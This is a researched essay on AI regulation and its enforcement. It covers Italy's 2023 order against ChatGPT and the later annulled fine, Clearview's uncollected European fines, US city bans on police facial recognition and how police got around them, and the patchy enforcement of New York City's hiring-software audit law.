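On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. Names, email addresses and the last four digits of subscribers' credit card numbers may also have leaked. Ten days later the president of Italy's data protection authority, known as the Garante, issued an emergency order without waiting for his fellow commissioners, who ratified it on 8 April.

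Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*, summarise the grounds for the order against OpenAI. The company had not told people that it was collecting their data and had no legal basis for training its models on it. The GDPR allows a company to process personal data only for one of a few listed reasons, such as the person's consent, a contract with them, or a "legitimate interest" that their own rights do not outweigh. ChatGPT also made false statements about real people, and nothing stopped children under 13 from using it, although OpenAI's terms excluded them. According to the translation in Diffchecker's *Provvedimento del 30 marzo 2023*, disobeying the order could bring criminal and administrative penalties.

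The Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The order did not require OpenAI to shut ChatGPT there, but the company responded by blocking Italian users. The block did not help Italians whose data OpenAI had already used in training, and someone in Madrid could still ask ChatGPT about a person in Milan. The Garante later covered these people in the conditions it set for ChatGPT's return.

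OpenAI asked for a meeting on 3 April, and its top managers spoke to the commissioners by video two days later. On 11 April, the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions. The table combines overlapping conditions and adds OpenAI's response, as the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) described it.

| Condition | Deadline in 2023 | OpenAI's response |
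| --- | --- | --- |
| Tell users and non-users how it trains on their data | 30 April | Published a new privacy policy and help pages |
| Let people object to the use of their data in training | 30 April | Offered online forms |
| Let people correct false statements about them, or have the data erased if correction is impossible | 30 April | Took requests, but was still studying how to make corrections |
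| Stop citing a contract as the legal basis for training on users' data | 30 April | Cited legitimate interest |
| Ask users their age and turn away minors | 30 April | Turned away under-13s, and admitted older minors who said a parent had agreed |
| Introduce proper age verification | Plan by 31 May, in use by 30 September | Chose an outside company, Yoti, on 29 September |
| Run a media campaign agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Gave a newspaper interview and placed notices in two papers, without prior agreement |

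ChatGPT returned on 28 April. The Hill's *OpenAI* (2023) describes OpenAI as having met the regulator's demands, but strictly it had not met all of them, since it could not yet correct false statements and it admitted some minors on their own word. The Garante accepted this with good reason, because OpenAI had conceded a right to object, which few people had expected of a chatbot maker that spring, and had extended it to users across Europe.

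The media campaign went worse. On 18 May the Garante protested that OpenAI had gone ahead without consulting it. In June it said the company's further plans for newspapers and television were unlikely to reach enough people, and it refused to let the company use its logo. By then ChatGPT was back online. The Garante could still impose a fine or a new block, but it had given up the immediate pressure that had brought OpenAI's managers to a meeting within a week.

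### The fine that a change of regulator undid

Under the GDPR, a company with a main establishment in one member state normally deals with that state's authority, which takes the lead for all the others. OpenAI had no recognised establishment in Europe in 2023, so any national authority could act against it. On 15 February 2024, less than three weeks after the Garante had formally charged the company, Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary and became its lead authority.

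The Garante continued to pursue OpenAI and on 2 November 2024 fined it 15 million euros for failing to report the leak, training without a legal basis, being insufficiently transparent, not checking users' ages and mishandling the media campaign. It also ordered the company to run public announcements for six months.

According to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026), the Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 on condition that OpenAI guarantee the full amount, then annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. The court relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the first one has already reached a final decision. The Garante argued that OpenAI's violations were complete before the Irish regulator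 took over. The court rejected this argument because accepting it would mean examining the violations before establishing which authority had the right to judge them.

Whether OpenAI broke the law therefore remains undecided. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) calls the judgment a procedural defeat for the Garante that in practice amounts to a defeat on the merits. The loss matters beyond Italy because the case was among the first big actions by any regulator against a maker of generative AI, as OpenAI's lawyers note in Wilson Sonsini's *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026).

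In Beetham's terms, the Garante failed at the first level of legitimacy because it acted outside the established rules. OpenAI brought the challenge, but an Italian judge upheld it, noting that other European authorities had handed their own OpenAI files to the regulator in Dublin. Those authorities had stopped supporting the Garante's claim to jurisdiction before it issued the fine.

The case also shows a kind of exit that the comparison with Bosnia left out, since a company can sometimes change its overseer and keep its product. OpenAI registered its Irish subsidiary four days after the leak, though the court made no finding about the company's motives, and many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. The emergency order took effect immediately and achieved its purpose within four weeks, but the investigation that followed took nineteen months to produce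 a fine, which gave the company time to come under a different authority.

### What the block did to Italian programmers

The sudden block also gave two economists at Monash University a natural experiment. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed more than 8,000 programmers on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. They subtracted the change in Austrian and French programmers' activity after the block from the change in Italian programmers' activity over the same days. Anything that affected the three countries equally, such as the approach of Easter, should cancel out.

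Among Italians who listed a company or other organisation on their profile, the chance of releasing finished software on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points relative to the other countries. That is about half the sample average of 2.4%. The drop lasted two working days, and Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant effect over the next three.

The halving was small in absolute terms. About 960 of the Italians in the sample listed an organisation, so it amounts to roughly 23 fewer releases over two days. Broader measures of these programmers' activity did not change significantly, and neither did releases by programmers who listed no organisation.

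Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced the first version with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). They added Spain, followed more than 36,000 users, and compared four working days before the block with four after it. This time they found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output, except that Italians became about a third less likely to close an "issue", GitHub's word for a logged bug or request. Less experienced users were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days after the block, and project owners accepted more of these users' proposed changes.

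Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that ChatGPT had been giving beginners code with errors they could not spot, but cannot rule out that it simply distracted them. Their measure of experience is rough, since they count anyone who opened a GitHub account in 2017 or later as less experienced. They warn governments about the economic cost of sudden bans, but the overall effect they found was close to zero, which does not support so strong a conclusion.

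They also found a jump in Italians' interest in tools that get round national blocks, and some increase in their use. Their data do not show how many people reached ChatGPT that way, and many employers forbid such tools at work. But people could clearly get round the block, and a programmer who respected it could still use rival chatbots or GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built with OpenAI's technology.

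A study of four working days can measure disruption and the first attempts to get around a block. It cannot show whether firms would have paid to switch suppliers, or whether programmers would have relearned what they had handed over to the chatbot. OpenAI was negotiating from the first week, so firms had little reason to pay for a replacement. The Italian data also cannot show whether a longer ban would do more damage, as lost work accumulates, or less, as people settle into substitutes.

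### Clearview and the uncollected fines

Clearview's case has lasted longer and involves more countries. After a formal notice from the French authority in November 2021, these decisions followed:

| Country | Date | Fine | What else the authority ordered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million | Delete Italians' data and stop collecting it |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million | Delete UK residents' data and stop collecting it |
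| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | Delete data on people in Greece and stop collecting it |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million | Delete data on people in France and stop collecting it |
| France | April 2023 | €5.2 million | Penalty for not complying with the previous order |
| Austria | 2023 | None | Delete the data of the man who had complained |
| Netherlands | September 2024 (announced) | €30.5 million | End the violations, or pay up to €5.1 million more |

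Clearview's fines total a little over 100 million euros. PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail* (2025) reports that the company ignored them and kept operating. Briefly's *Clearview AI faces criminal heat for ignoring EU data fines* cites the Austrian privacy group noyb as saying that Clearview has paid none of the fines from EU countries and that the authorities found no way to enforce them. noyb has itself brought complaints against Clearview, but France's second fine supports its account. Clearview's database has also grown, from about 20 billion images at the time of the British fine to more than 60 billion in 2025, by the company's own count.

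Even a willing company would find it difficult to obey. OpenAI could block Italy by checking where a connection came from, but a photograph scraped from the web does not show where the person in it lives. Clearview made a similar point in response to the French fine. To remove every French resident from its database, it would have to identify them all or delete most of the database.

Clearview's main defence is that European law does not apply to it. It has no office in the EU and says it has no customers there. It lost its right to appeal the Dutch decision by not formally objecting, but its chief legal officer called the decision unlawful and unenforceable. The company did go to court in Britain.

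In the UK, Clearview initially won. The First-tier Tribunal overturned the fine in October 2023 because Clearview served only law enforcement and security agencies outside the UK and EU, and their contractors, as DLA Piper's *ICO v Clearview* (2025) explains. Biometric Update's *UK tribunal reinstates fine against Clearview AI, clarifies GDPR scope* notes that the tribunal based its decision on the kind of activity, not the company's location. The tribunal thought that data protection law did not cover work done for foreign governments.

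The Information Commissioner, Britain's data regulator, appealed. On 6 October 2025 the Upper Tribunal held that he did have jurisdiction. It ruled that having a foreign state as a customer does not give a private company that state's exemption, and that collecting and sorting faces so that others can identify people counts as monitoring them. The ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) records that Clearview won permission in December to take the case to the Court of Appeal. Even if the Commissioner finally wins on jurisdiction, the lower tribunal must still hear Clearview's objections to the substance of the fine, according to A&O Shearman's *Upper Tribunal finds in favour of ICO in appeal against First-tier Tribunal*. As of March 2026, nearly four years after the fine, nobody had ruled on those objections.

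### Why one firm negotiated and the other did not

OpenAI wanted Italian users and hoped to sell to European businesses, so a block hurt it every day. Clearview had no European sales to lose and kept its assets in the United States, so its fines could hurt it only if somebody managed to collect them. As a hypothetical example, if Clearview saw a 1% chance of ever having to pay, 100 million euros in fines would have an expected cost of 1 million euros.

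Clearview's behaviour in the United States, where a court had power over its money and its customers, supports this explanation. In May 2022, the same month as the British fine, the company settled a lawsuit in Illinois by agreeing to stop selling access to its database to most private businesses anywhere in the country.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, complicates the contrast because it had Italian users and still refused to comply. In January 2025 the Garante asked it what personal data it collected and where it stored the data. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, as it had ordered OpenAI to do. By then DeepSeek's app had disappeared from Italian app stores, but its website kept working, and anyone could already download the model and run it elsewhere.

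Yet DeepSeek did bargain with another Italian regulator. The competition authority opened a case in June 2025 over the company's weak warnings that its chatbot could produce false information, and closed it after DeepSeek promised clearer ones. Clearer warnings required little of DeepSeek, whereas accepting the Garante's order would have meant conceding that European data law governed the whole service. A firm's response therefore depends partly on whether it wants the market, but also on how much compliance requires and what precedent it sets.

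### The case for acting alone, and its cost

Regulators who act alone can move quickly. In March 2023 Europe had no common position on chatbots, and the EU's AI Act was still a draft. Clifford Chance's *The Italian Data Protection Authority halts ChatGPT's data processing operations* (2023) quotes one of the firm's lawyers, who called the order a "wake-up call" that would speed up a European response. She was right, as Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* records that the European Data Protection Board discussed the Garante's order and set up a task force. Users in countries whose regulators had done nothing also got the opt-out form.

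That argument is strongest for the first order and weakens as other authorities get involved. By November 2024 a common procedure existed and the Irish authority had taken charge, so the Garante could no longer say that nobody else would act. It could still doubt how vigorously the Irish authority would pursue the case. PPC Land cites noyb's claim that only 0.6% of the fines that authority had imposed on large companies had been collected, though billions were still under appeal.

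The objection to unenforced orders follows from Levi's point that people comply more readily when they believe others do. A European start-up that spends money on data protection while Clearview ignores 100 million euros in fines has reason to feel foolish. Each new fine may then draw attention to the authorities' weakness, much as Floridi says of declarations that nobody enforces.

There is little evidence so far that Clearview's refusal to pay has encouraged other companies to defy regulators. Italy fined Clearview thirteen months before it acted against OpenAI, yet OpenAI asked for a meeting within days of that action. A company with European customers cannot easily copy Clearview, because European authorities can reach its revenue there. DeepSeek made the same argument as Clearview in 2025, but there is no evidence that it got the argument from Clearview or would have obeyed if Clearview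 had paid. Companies that, like Clearview, collect data on Europeans without selling to them are more likely to have been emboldened, but nobody has studied whether they have been.

An uncollected fine can also serve as a warning to European police forces and businesses that using Clearview would expose them to penalties, and they cannot move out of regulators' reach. This protects people from searches by their own police but not by foreign police.

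noyb has tried to give Clearview's managers something to lose. On 28 October 2025 it filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its executives, who according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) could face personal liability and even prison. The GDPR leaves criminal penalties to each member state, and Austria is among those that have created them. A company can do without European customers fairly easily, but its executives may be less willing to give up travelling to Europe.

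## City bans on police use of facial recognition in the United States

Some of the American governments that oversee Clearview's customers have banned their police from using facial recognition from any supplier. San Francisco was the first city to do so, in May 2019. The seven and a half years since then are long enough for crime to rise and fall again, and for voters and councils to change their minds. They are less useful for judging how well officers obey the bans, because much of the evidence of breaches comes from police departments' records of their own conduct.

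### What the bans forbid

Police mostly use facial recognition after a crime. An officer takes a still from a surveillance camera, and software searches a database of mugshots or other photographs for the most similar faces. In live recognition, software checks the face of everyone who passes a camera against a list of wanted people and sends an alert when it finds a match.

The San Francisco Administrative Code makes it unlawful for any city department to "obtain, retain, access, or use" facial recognition. Later in 2019, the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, passed an amendment that applies the ban to city-issued software and devices and also covers information obtained from facial recognition. The EFF, a digital rights group, argues that a ban needs to cover such information because officers could otherwise ask someone else to run the search.

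The ban at first changed little for San Francisco's police, who, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal, had stopped testing facial recognition in 2017. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, still objected, telling Fortune (2019) that good oversight and guidance would be enough.

Many other cities passed bans after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020. Austin passed its ban the next month, in a resolution that also restricted tear gas and chokeholds. The council of Jackson, Mississippi, objected that the software misidentified women, children and people of colour. Portland, Oregon, was the first city to restrict use by businesses as well as government, according to New America's *With Congress Passing on Police Surveillance Bills, Cities and States Take up*.

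By the count in Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police*, about 18 cities had bans by the end of 2020 and five more followed in 2021, but none did in 2022 or 2023. The Security Industry Association, a trade group, counted 21 cities or counties plus Vermont in 2024. The totals probably differ because people disagree about what counts as a ban. Both count the places that passed one, so neither shows how many bans are still in force. The best-documented cases went in different directions:

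| Place | Adopted | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| San Francisco | 2019 | Ban still in the city's code, but voters loosened the rules around it in 2024 |
| California (temporary state ban) | 2019 | Expired at the end of 2022 |
| Austin | 2020 | Still in force in 2024, though police had broken it |
| New Orleans | 2020 | Narrowed in 2022 to allow searches in violent crime cases |
| Virginia (local police) | 2021 | Replaced with rules in 2022 |
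| Milwaukee (police chief's order) | 2026 | Still in force in April 2026 |

California's senators tried and failed to make their state's ban permanent, CPO Magazine reports. Virginia's new rules still prohibit live surveillance and bar police from using a match as probable cause for a warrant. According to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Cities Are Backing Off Banning Facial Recognition as Crime Rises* (2022), officers who misuse the technology can face a misdemeanour charge. Lashrecse Aird, who led the campaign for Virginia's original law, said companies wanted to use its replacement as a model for defeating bans elsewhere.

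### San Francisco

San Francisco's police broke the ban within two years. MacMillan (2024) reported in the Washington Post that they had asked outside agencies for at least five facial recognition searches, none of which produced a match. A police spokesman said the requests violated the ordinance and the department had not authorised them. The city imposed no consequences on the department, and the spokesman would not say whether it had disciplined anyone.

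The five searches came to light because the ordinance requires the police to report each year on their use of surveillance technology, though no penalty followed. The San Francisco Police Department lists an addendum on facial recognition among its reports for 2022. Chesa Boudin, a former district attorney, believes police used the technology more often than they disclosed, but the department denies this.

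In March 2024, San Francisco voters approved Proposition E, which loosened the rules on police technology. Police previously needed approval from the Board of Supervisors before using a new surveillance tool. They can now use one for a year before submitting a policy to the Board, and can keep using it after that unless the Board votes to disapprove.

The rules also exempt police cameras and drones, under certain conditions, from the chapter of the code that contains the facial recognition ban. SFist's *SFPD Skirting SF's Facial Recognition Ban by Just Farming Requests Out* (2024) takes this to mean that police drones may carry facial recognition, but the wording is less clear. The ban applies "notwithstanding" the rest of the chapter, which suggests that it overrides the exemption. However, if the chapter no longer applies to drones, the ban may not apply to them either.

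San Francisco has since moved both to loosen and to tighten its oversight of surveillance technology. *Provision in Megabill Could Lead to More Surveillance in SF* (Bultman, 2026) reports that the Board was due in July 2026 to consider a large bill that would further reduce this oversight. But in September the city tightened its rules on cameras that read number plates, after an audit found that federal and out-of-state agencies had improperly searched the data. Police can now consult the data for 30 days instead of 12 months, according to CBS News' *San Francisco tightens rules on automated license plate reader cameras*.

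### New Orleans

The New Orleans City Council voted six to one in December 2020 to ban facial recognition and three other surveillance technologies. The local news site The Lens had revealed a month earlier that police were using facial recognition, which they had denied for years, according to its article *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing*.

Homicide reports in New Orleans then rose 67% over two years compared with the previous two, according to *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (Dave, 2022). Mayor LaToya Cantrell and several business and civic groups asked for the return of facial recognition, and in July 2022 the council voted 4–2 to let police request searches when investigating violent crimes. A coalition that included the privacy group EPIC (2022) had argued that the surveillance tools had no demonstrated effect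 on crime.

The council added safeguards in August. According to The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022), it had planned to require a judge's approval for each search, but the judges objected that they did not understand the technology well enough. The final rules required the police to send each image to a state centre, where two trained examiners had to agree on a match, and to report their searches to the council. Investigators complained that this process took too long. According to The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025), the process had led to one arrest since October 2022.

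Officers meanwhile had a much faster source in Project NOLA, a nonprofit founded by former police officer Bryan Lagarde. It has access to about 5,000 cameras on private buildings in the city, roughly 200 of which can recognise faces live. From early 2023 it sent the names and locations of possible matches to officers' phones. It claims its facial recognition played a part in at least 34 arrests, though nobody can verify the number. At least four of the people arrested were charged only with nonviolent crimes. The police included none of these cases in their reports to the council.

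The district attorney, Jason Williams, compared an alert from Project NOLA to a tip from a neighbour looking out of her window. The comparison would be fair if Project NOLA had acted entirely on its own, but the Post found many cases in which police had asked Lagarde to help identify or locate a suspect.

Anne Kirkpatrick, the police superintendent, stopped the automated alerts in April 2025, after the Post started requesting records and a month before it published its story. Two council members proposed an ordinance to expand police use of facial recognition. The council postponed the debate several times, and one sponsor withdrew the proposal in August (Axios, *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion*, 2025).

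In December, Project NOLA was still sending the police what Lagarde called "unsolicited" tips. Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025) quotes Sarah Whittington of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Louisiana, who thought the city had "defaulted to a private model". Kirkpatrick wanted the city to run its own live system instead. Whittington said that plan had stalled because people feared the federal government would take control of the system for immigration enforcement.

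The same worry came up again in 2026. On 31 August, New Orleans announced that it would not apply to a federal programme that funds police technology in exchange for local officials' help with deportations, according to Truthout's *Trump Wants “Model Cities” With High-Tech Police. New Orleans Just Said “No”*. In September, a local campaigner complained that nobody had been held accountable for breaking the facial recognition rules, in an opinion piece for The Lens, *It is time for New Orleans to pause on surveillance technology*.

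### Searches by other agencies

Austin's council anticipated borrowed searches when it drafted its ban, but the ban did not prevent them. It forbade city employees to use information obtained from facial recognition, except in emergencies that the city manager approved. MacMillan found that Austin officers still received the results of at least 13 searches from a neighbouring department, some of which appeared to produce matches. A police spokeswoman said neither the department nor the city had authorised the searches.

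Some police chiefs have argued that accepting another agency's results does not break a ban. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition Despite Bans* (2021) describes such a dispute in Northampton, Massachusetts, where an ACLU lawyer replied that the law forbade spending even staff time on facial recognition. In 2020, Pittsburgh councilman Ricky Burgess told colleagues that their ban was "window dressing" because the city's police used the technology through the state and the council could not control that use.

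Burgess may have overstated the case. San Francisco and Austin had 18 documented searches between them over several years, whereas Detroit, which never banned the technology, ran 136 in 2021 alone. A ban that officers sometimes break could still prevent most searches. The comparison is rough, since San Francisco's police had rarely used the technology before the ban and nobody knows how many searches went unrecorded.

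### Milwaukee, where a ban has held so far

Milwaukee's police stopped using other agencies to run facial recognition searches in February 2026. They had disclosed the practice in April 2025, but some members of the Fire and Police Commission, a civilian body that oversees the department, did not learn that it was continuing until a hearing on 5 February. Residents testified against the technology at that hearing for more than three hours. The department had no written procedure for the searches, and one commissioner said she trusted the police less than before.

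The next day Chief Jeffrey Norman banned his officers from using facial recognition and dropped plans to buy it. The department still thought the technology was useful but said public trust was "far more valuable". The county sheriff also gave up on it, and *How public concern stopped facial recognition technology in Milwaukee* (Morales and Gutierrez, 2026) reported in April that both agencies had stopped.

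Two months of reported compliance is a short record, but there are good reasons to expect compliance to outlast San Francisco's. Norman gave the order himself and can discipline officers who ignore it. The order also covers searches by other agencies, which were the department's only access to the technology, so he had no expensive system to defend. He also faced a credible threat from the commission. A 2023 state law had taken away its power to make police policy but left it able to issue directives to the chief, and three commissioners openly discussed doing so (Jannene, 2026, *Facing Pushback, MPD Halts Use of Facial Recognition Technology*). The arrangement's weakness is that a chief can withdraw his own order.

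Detroit has better numbers, although it only restricts facial recognition and does not ban it. Its police made 100 searches in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* attributes part of the drop to lawsuits by people the police had wrongly arrested, and to a 2024 settlement that led to stricter procedures. These plaintiffs could make a violation expensive, which residents of San Francisco and New Orleans mostly could not do.

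### The police case and the reply

Police argue that facial recognition produces leads they would not otherwise get. Kirkpatrick said it helped her officers identify one of ten prisoners who escaped from a New Orleans jail in May 2025. The Milwaukee Police Association, a union, says officers don't arrest anyone on a match without further investigation, and it wanted safeguards instead of a ban. Kirkpatrick also argues that a city cannot protect privacy by leaving the technology to a private business. This is a strong argument in New Orleans, where the private network was already running.

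But officers sometimes make arrests without further investigation. In Reno, Nevada, a police officer arrested a man whom a casino's system had flagged, even though the man was carrying identification that contradicted the match. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, the officer testified in January 2026 that he had needed corroboration for the arrest and had none. In another case, Randal Reid spent several days in jail over crimes in Louisiana, a state he says he had never visited. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her for robbery and carjacking.

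By 2024, The Washington Post had identified at least seven wrongful arrests involving facial recognition, six of them of Black people. A year later, the total was at least eight. The true number is probably higher, since police often do not tell defendants that software identified them. No one can calculate an error rate without knowing how many searches police make.

The evidence for the benefits is also weak. Only one of Detroit's nine facial recognition searches in 2025 produced a lead. Katie Kinsey of New York University's Policing Project told Milwaukee's commissioners that the technology's benefits were unproven but its risks were real.

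The wrongful arrests support a strict corroboration requirement at least as well as they support a ban. The stronger argument for a ban is the ACLU's objection that live recognition lets a government track anyone who walks down a street. Better software makes that objection more serious.

### Why the bans weakened

Crime explains the timing of the reversals well. New Orleans and Virginia both relaxed their restrictions in 2022, when violence was a major public concern, and no city passed a new ban that year or the next. But falling crime did not restore the New Orleans ban. By 2025 violent crime there was at historic lows, and city officials still cited individual attacks as grounds for giving the police stronger tools. Once the police had the technology, they could also credit it for the drop in crime, as San Francisco's police do with their number-plate cameras.

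Public opinion has shifted again, this time because of immigration enforcement and outside access to police data. Tempe, Arizona, voted six to one in October 2026 to ban number-plate readers, after reports that police agencies elsewhere had misused them. In November, Atlanta's council debated requiring a full council vote before police deploy facial recognition.

Better accuracy has mattered less than one might expect. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has found that the best algorithms now perform almost equally well across demographic groups, though most algorithms still misidentify women, older people and people with darker skin more often. The improvement weakens the reason Jackson's council gave for its ban. But supporters of the reversal in New Orleans cited the murder rate, and opponents of the technology in Milwaukee were as concerned about mass surveillance as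 about mistakes.

Even very accurate software makes many mistakes if police use it on a whole city. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system wrongly matches one in every ten million pairs of faces it compares, and that 100,000 people pass its cameras each day. Project NOLA's watch lists held about 250 people in December 2025. Comparing every passer-by with those lists would take 25 million comparisons a day and produce two or three false alerts. Project NOLA said in 2023 that its database held more than 30,000 people. Comparing every passer-by with all of them would produce about 300 false alerts a day.

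Exceptions did some damage to the bans, but officers in New Orleans found the legal exception too slow to be useful. An exception that police cannot use in practice satisfies the council but does not reduce demand for a faster option.

Weak penalties are a better explanation for the breaches. In Levi's account of compliance, an officer who expects no punishment obeys a ban only if he thinks it is right or values obeying the law for its own sake. Many officers think these bans are wrong. Tempe's new ordinance allows the city to dismiss employees who violate it and provides for civil or criminal penalties, but it is too recent to show whether these penalties reduce breaches.

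A city also has no authority over most of the agencies and businesses around it. In 2026, a casino's facial recognition wrongly linked a New Orleans man to a crime, and the casino passed the information to the police, according to his account in The Lens' *Recognition is powerful. Accountability is even more powerful* (2026). Rules on police use would not have stopped the casino from running the software. A law like Portland's, which also restricts businesses, would cover a local casino but not a state agency or the police in the next town.

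The comparison with Bosnia suggested that people would mostly respond to territorial rules by quietly disobeying them and to technical barriers by finding substitutes. An officer who asks someone outside the city's control to run a facial recognition search does both, because he breaks the city's rule by using a substitute. When substitutes are this easy to get and free to use, a council that controls only its own police may lose control about as easily as a company whose customers can buy from a rival.

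## New York City's mandatory audits of hiring software

City councils also regulate how private companies use AI. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that screen job applicants with software to have an independent auditor check the software for bias every year, and to publish the results. The council passed the law in late 2021, but the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces it, delayed enforcement twice while writing the rules, until 5 July 2023. The law has now been enforced for three years and four months, long enough for three rounds of annual audits, but the most careful count of employers dates from the autumn of 2023, so the law's start is easier to judge than what has happened since.

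### What employers must do

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring and promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool meets that test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in some other way. An employer that treats the output as one of several equal factors falls outside the law.

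DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide for employers, explains that the law covers screening at any stage, but not searches for people who have yet to apply. The employer is responsible for the audit. The software's vendor has no duty under the law but may arrange an audit for its customers. The city does not approve auditors, but they must not work for the employer or the vendor, have been involved in developing or using the tool, or have a significant financial interest in either company. The company that commissions the audit, normally the employer, chooses and pays the auditor.

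The main figure in an audit is the *impact ratio*. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines it as a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 700 people apply for jobs at one company:

| Group | Applicants | Passed by the software | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 400 | 200 | 50% | 1.00 |
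| Women | 300 | 105 | 35% | 0.70 |

The women's ratio is 35% divided by 50%, or 0.70. If the software gives scores instead of passing or rejecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The audit must cover sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. The auditor can leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which here means fewer than 14 people.

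American regulators and courts often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so the company in the example could publish its ratio of 0.70 and keep using the software, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

Employers must post a summary of the audit online, with the selection rates, the impact ratios, the number of applicants and the source of the data. At least ten business days before using such a tool, they must also tell applicants who live in the city that they will use it and what it assesses. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, calculate a maximum of $547,500 a year, but note that the law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job advertisement.

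### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Wright and colleagues also counted how many employers had published anything. They started with 568 employers, most of which had recently hired Cornell University graduates, removed those far from New York, and picked 391 of the remaining 511 at random. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 Cornell students searched these employers' websites and job listings as an applicant might, for up to 30 minutes each.

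The researchers found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The original list included employers the researchers already knew had published audits, so the overall rate of 5% is probably higher than the rate among New York employers in general.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. An employer for which the students found no audit might not use such software, or might use it in a way the law does not cover. It might have emailed applicants its notices, which the students would not have seen because they did not submit applications. Or it might have posted the audit somewhere the students did not look. But it might also never have heard of the law, still be looking for an auditor, or have hidden a bad result. Outsiders can therefore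 count the employers that comply but cannot tell which of the others are in breach, a situation Wright and colleagues call *null compliance*.

When the researchers followed up by email, 26 employers completed their survey, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One company used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes other employers doing the same, even though nobody was enforcing the law. Complying by dropping the tools reduces bias from software but may not reduce discrimination, because the law requires no audit of the people who screen applicants instead.

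Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, which is suspiciously few. Yet people who worked for audit firms told researchers in a companion study that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fell short of that threshold. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues cannot prove that employers hid bad results, but they know of one employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

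Pooling data can also hide a poor result. The rules allow an employer to rely on an audit that combines its own data with data from other users of the same software. Suppose the company in the example shares its audit with a larger one, where the software passes 50% of 4,000 men and 48% of 3,000 women. The women's ratio is 0.94 in the combined data but still 0.70 at the first company.

### The state checks the city

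In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, published a review that called the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective". *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, describes the review in detail. They wrote it for DCI, a consultancy that offers bias audits and so gains if employers expect stricter enforcement.

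DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received extremely few, partly because complaints often didn't reach it. DLA Piper notes that when the auditors called 311, the city's public hotline, to report hiring software, 75% of their calls never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer instead.

DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The state auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the way companies had posted the results. Because these violations are only potential and one company may account for several, 17 in 32 is not a violation rate. The review did not cover employers that had published nothing, where the more serious breaches are likely to be.

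The department did not use the official workbook it had for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, although it could have. The capacity gap was therefore partly a failure to use skills and procedures the city already had.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer checks of published audits. It refused to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had identified. These refusals considerably weaken its claim about non-compliance, because a department that receives few complaints and declines to find out why would have little evidence of non-compliance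 even if it were common.

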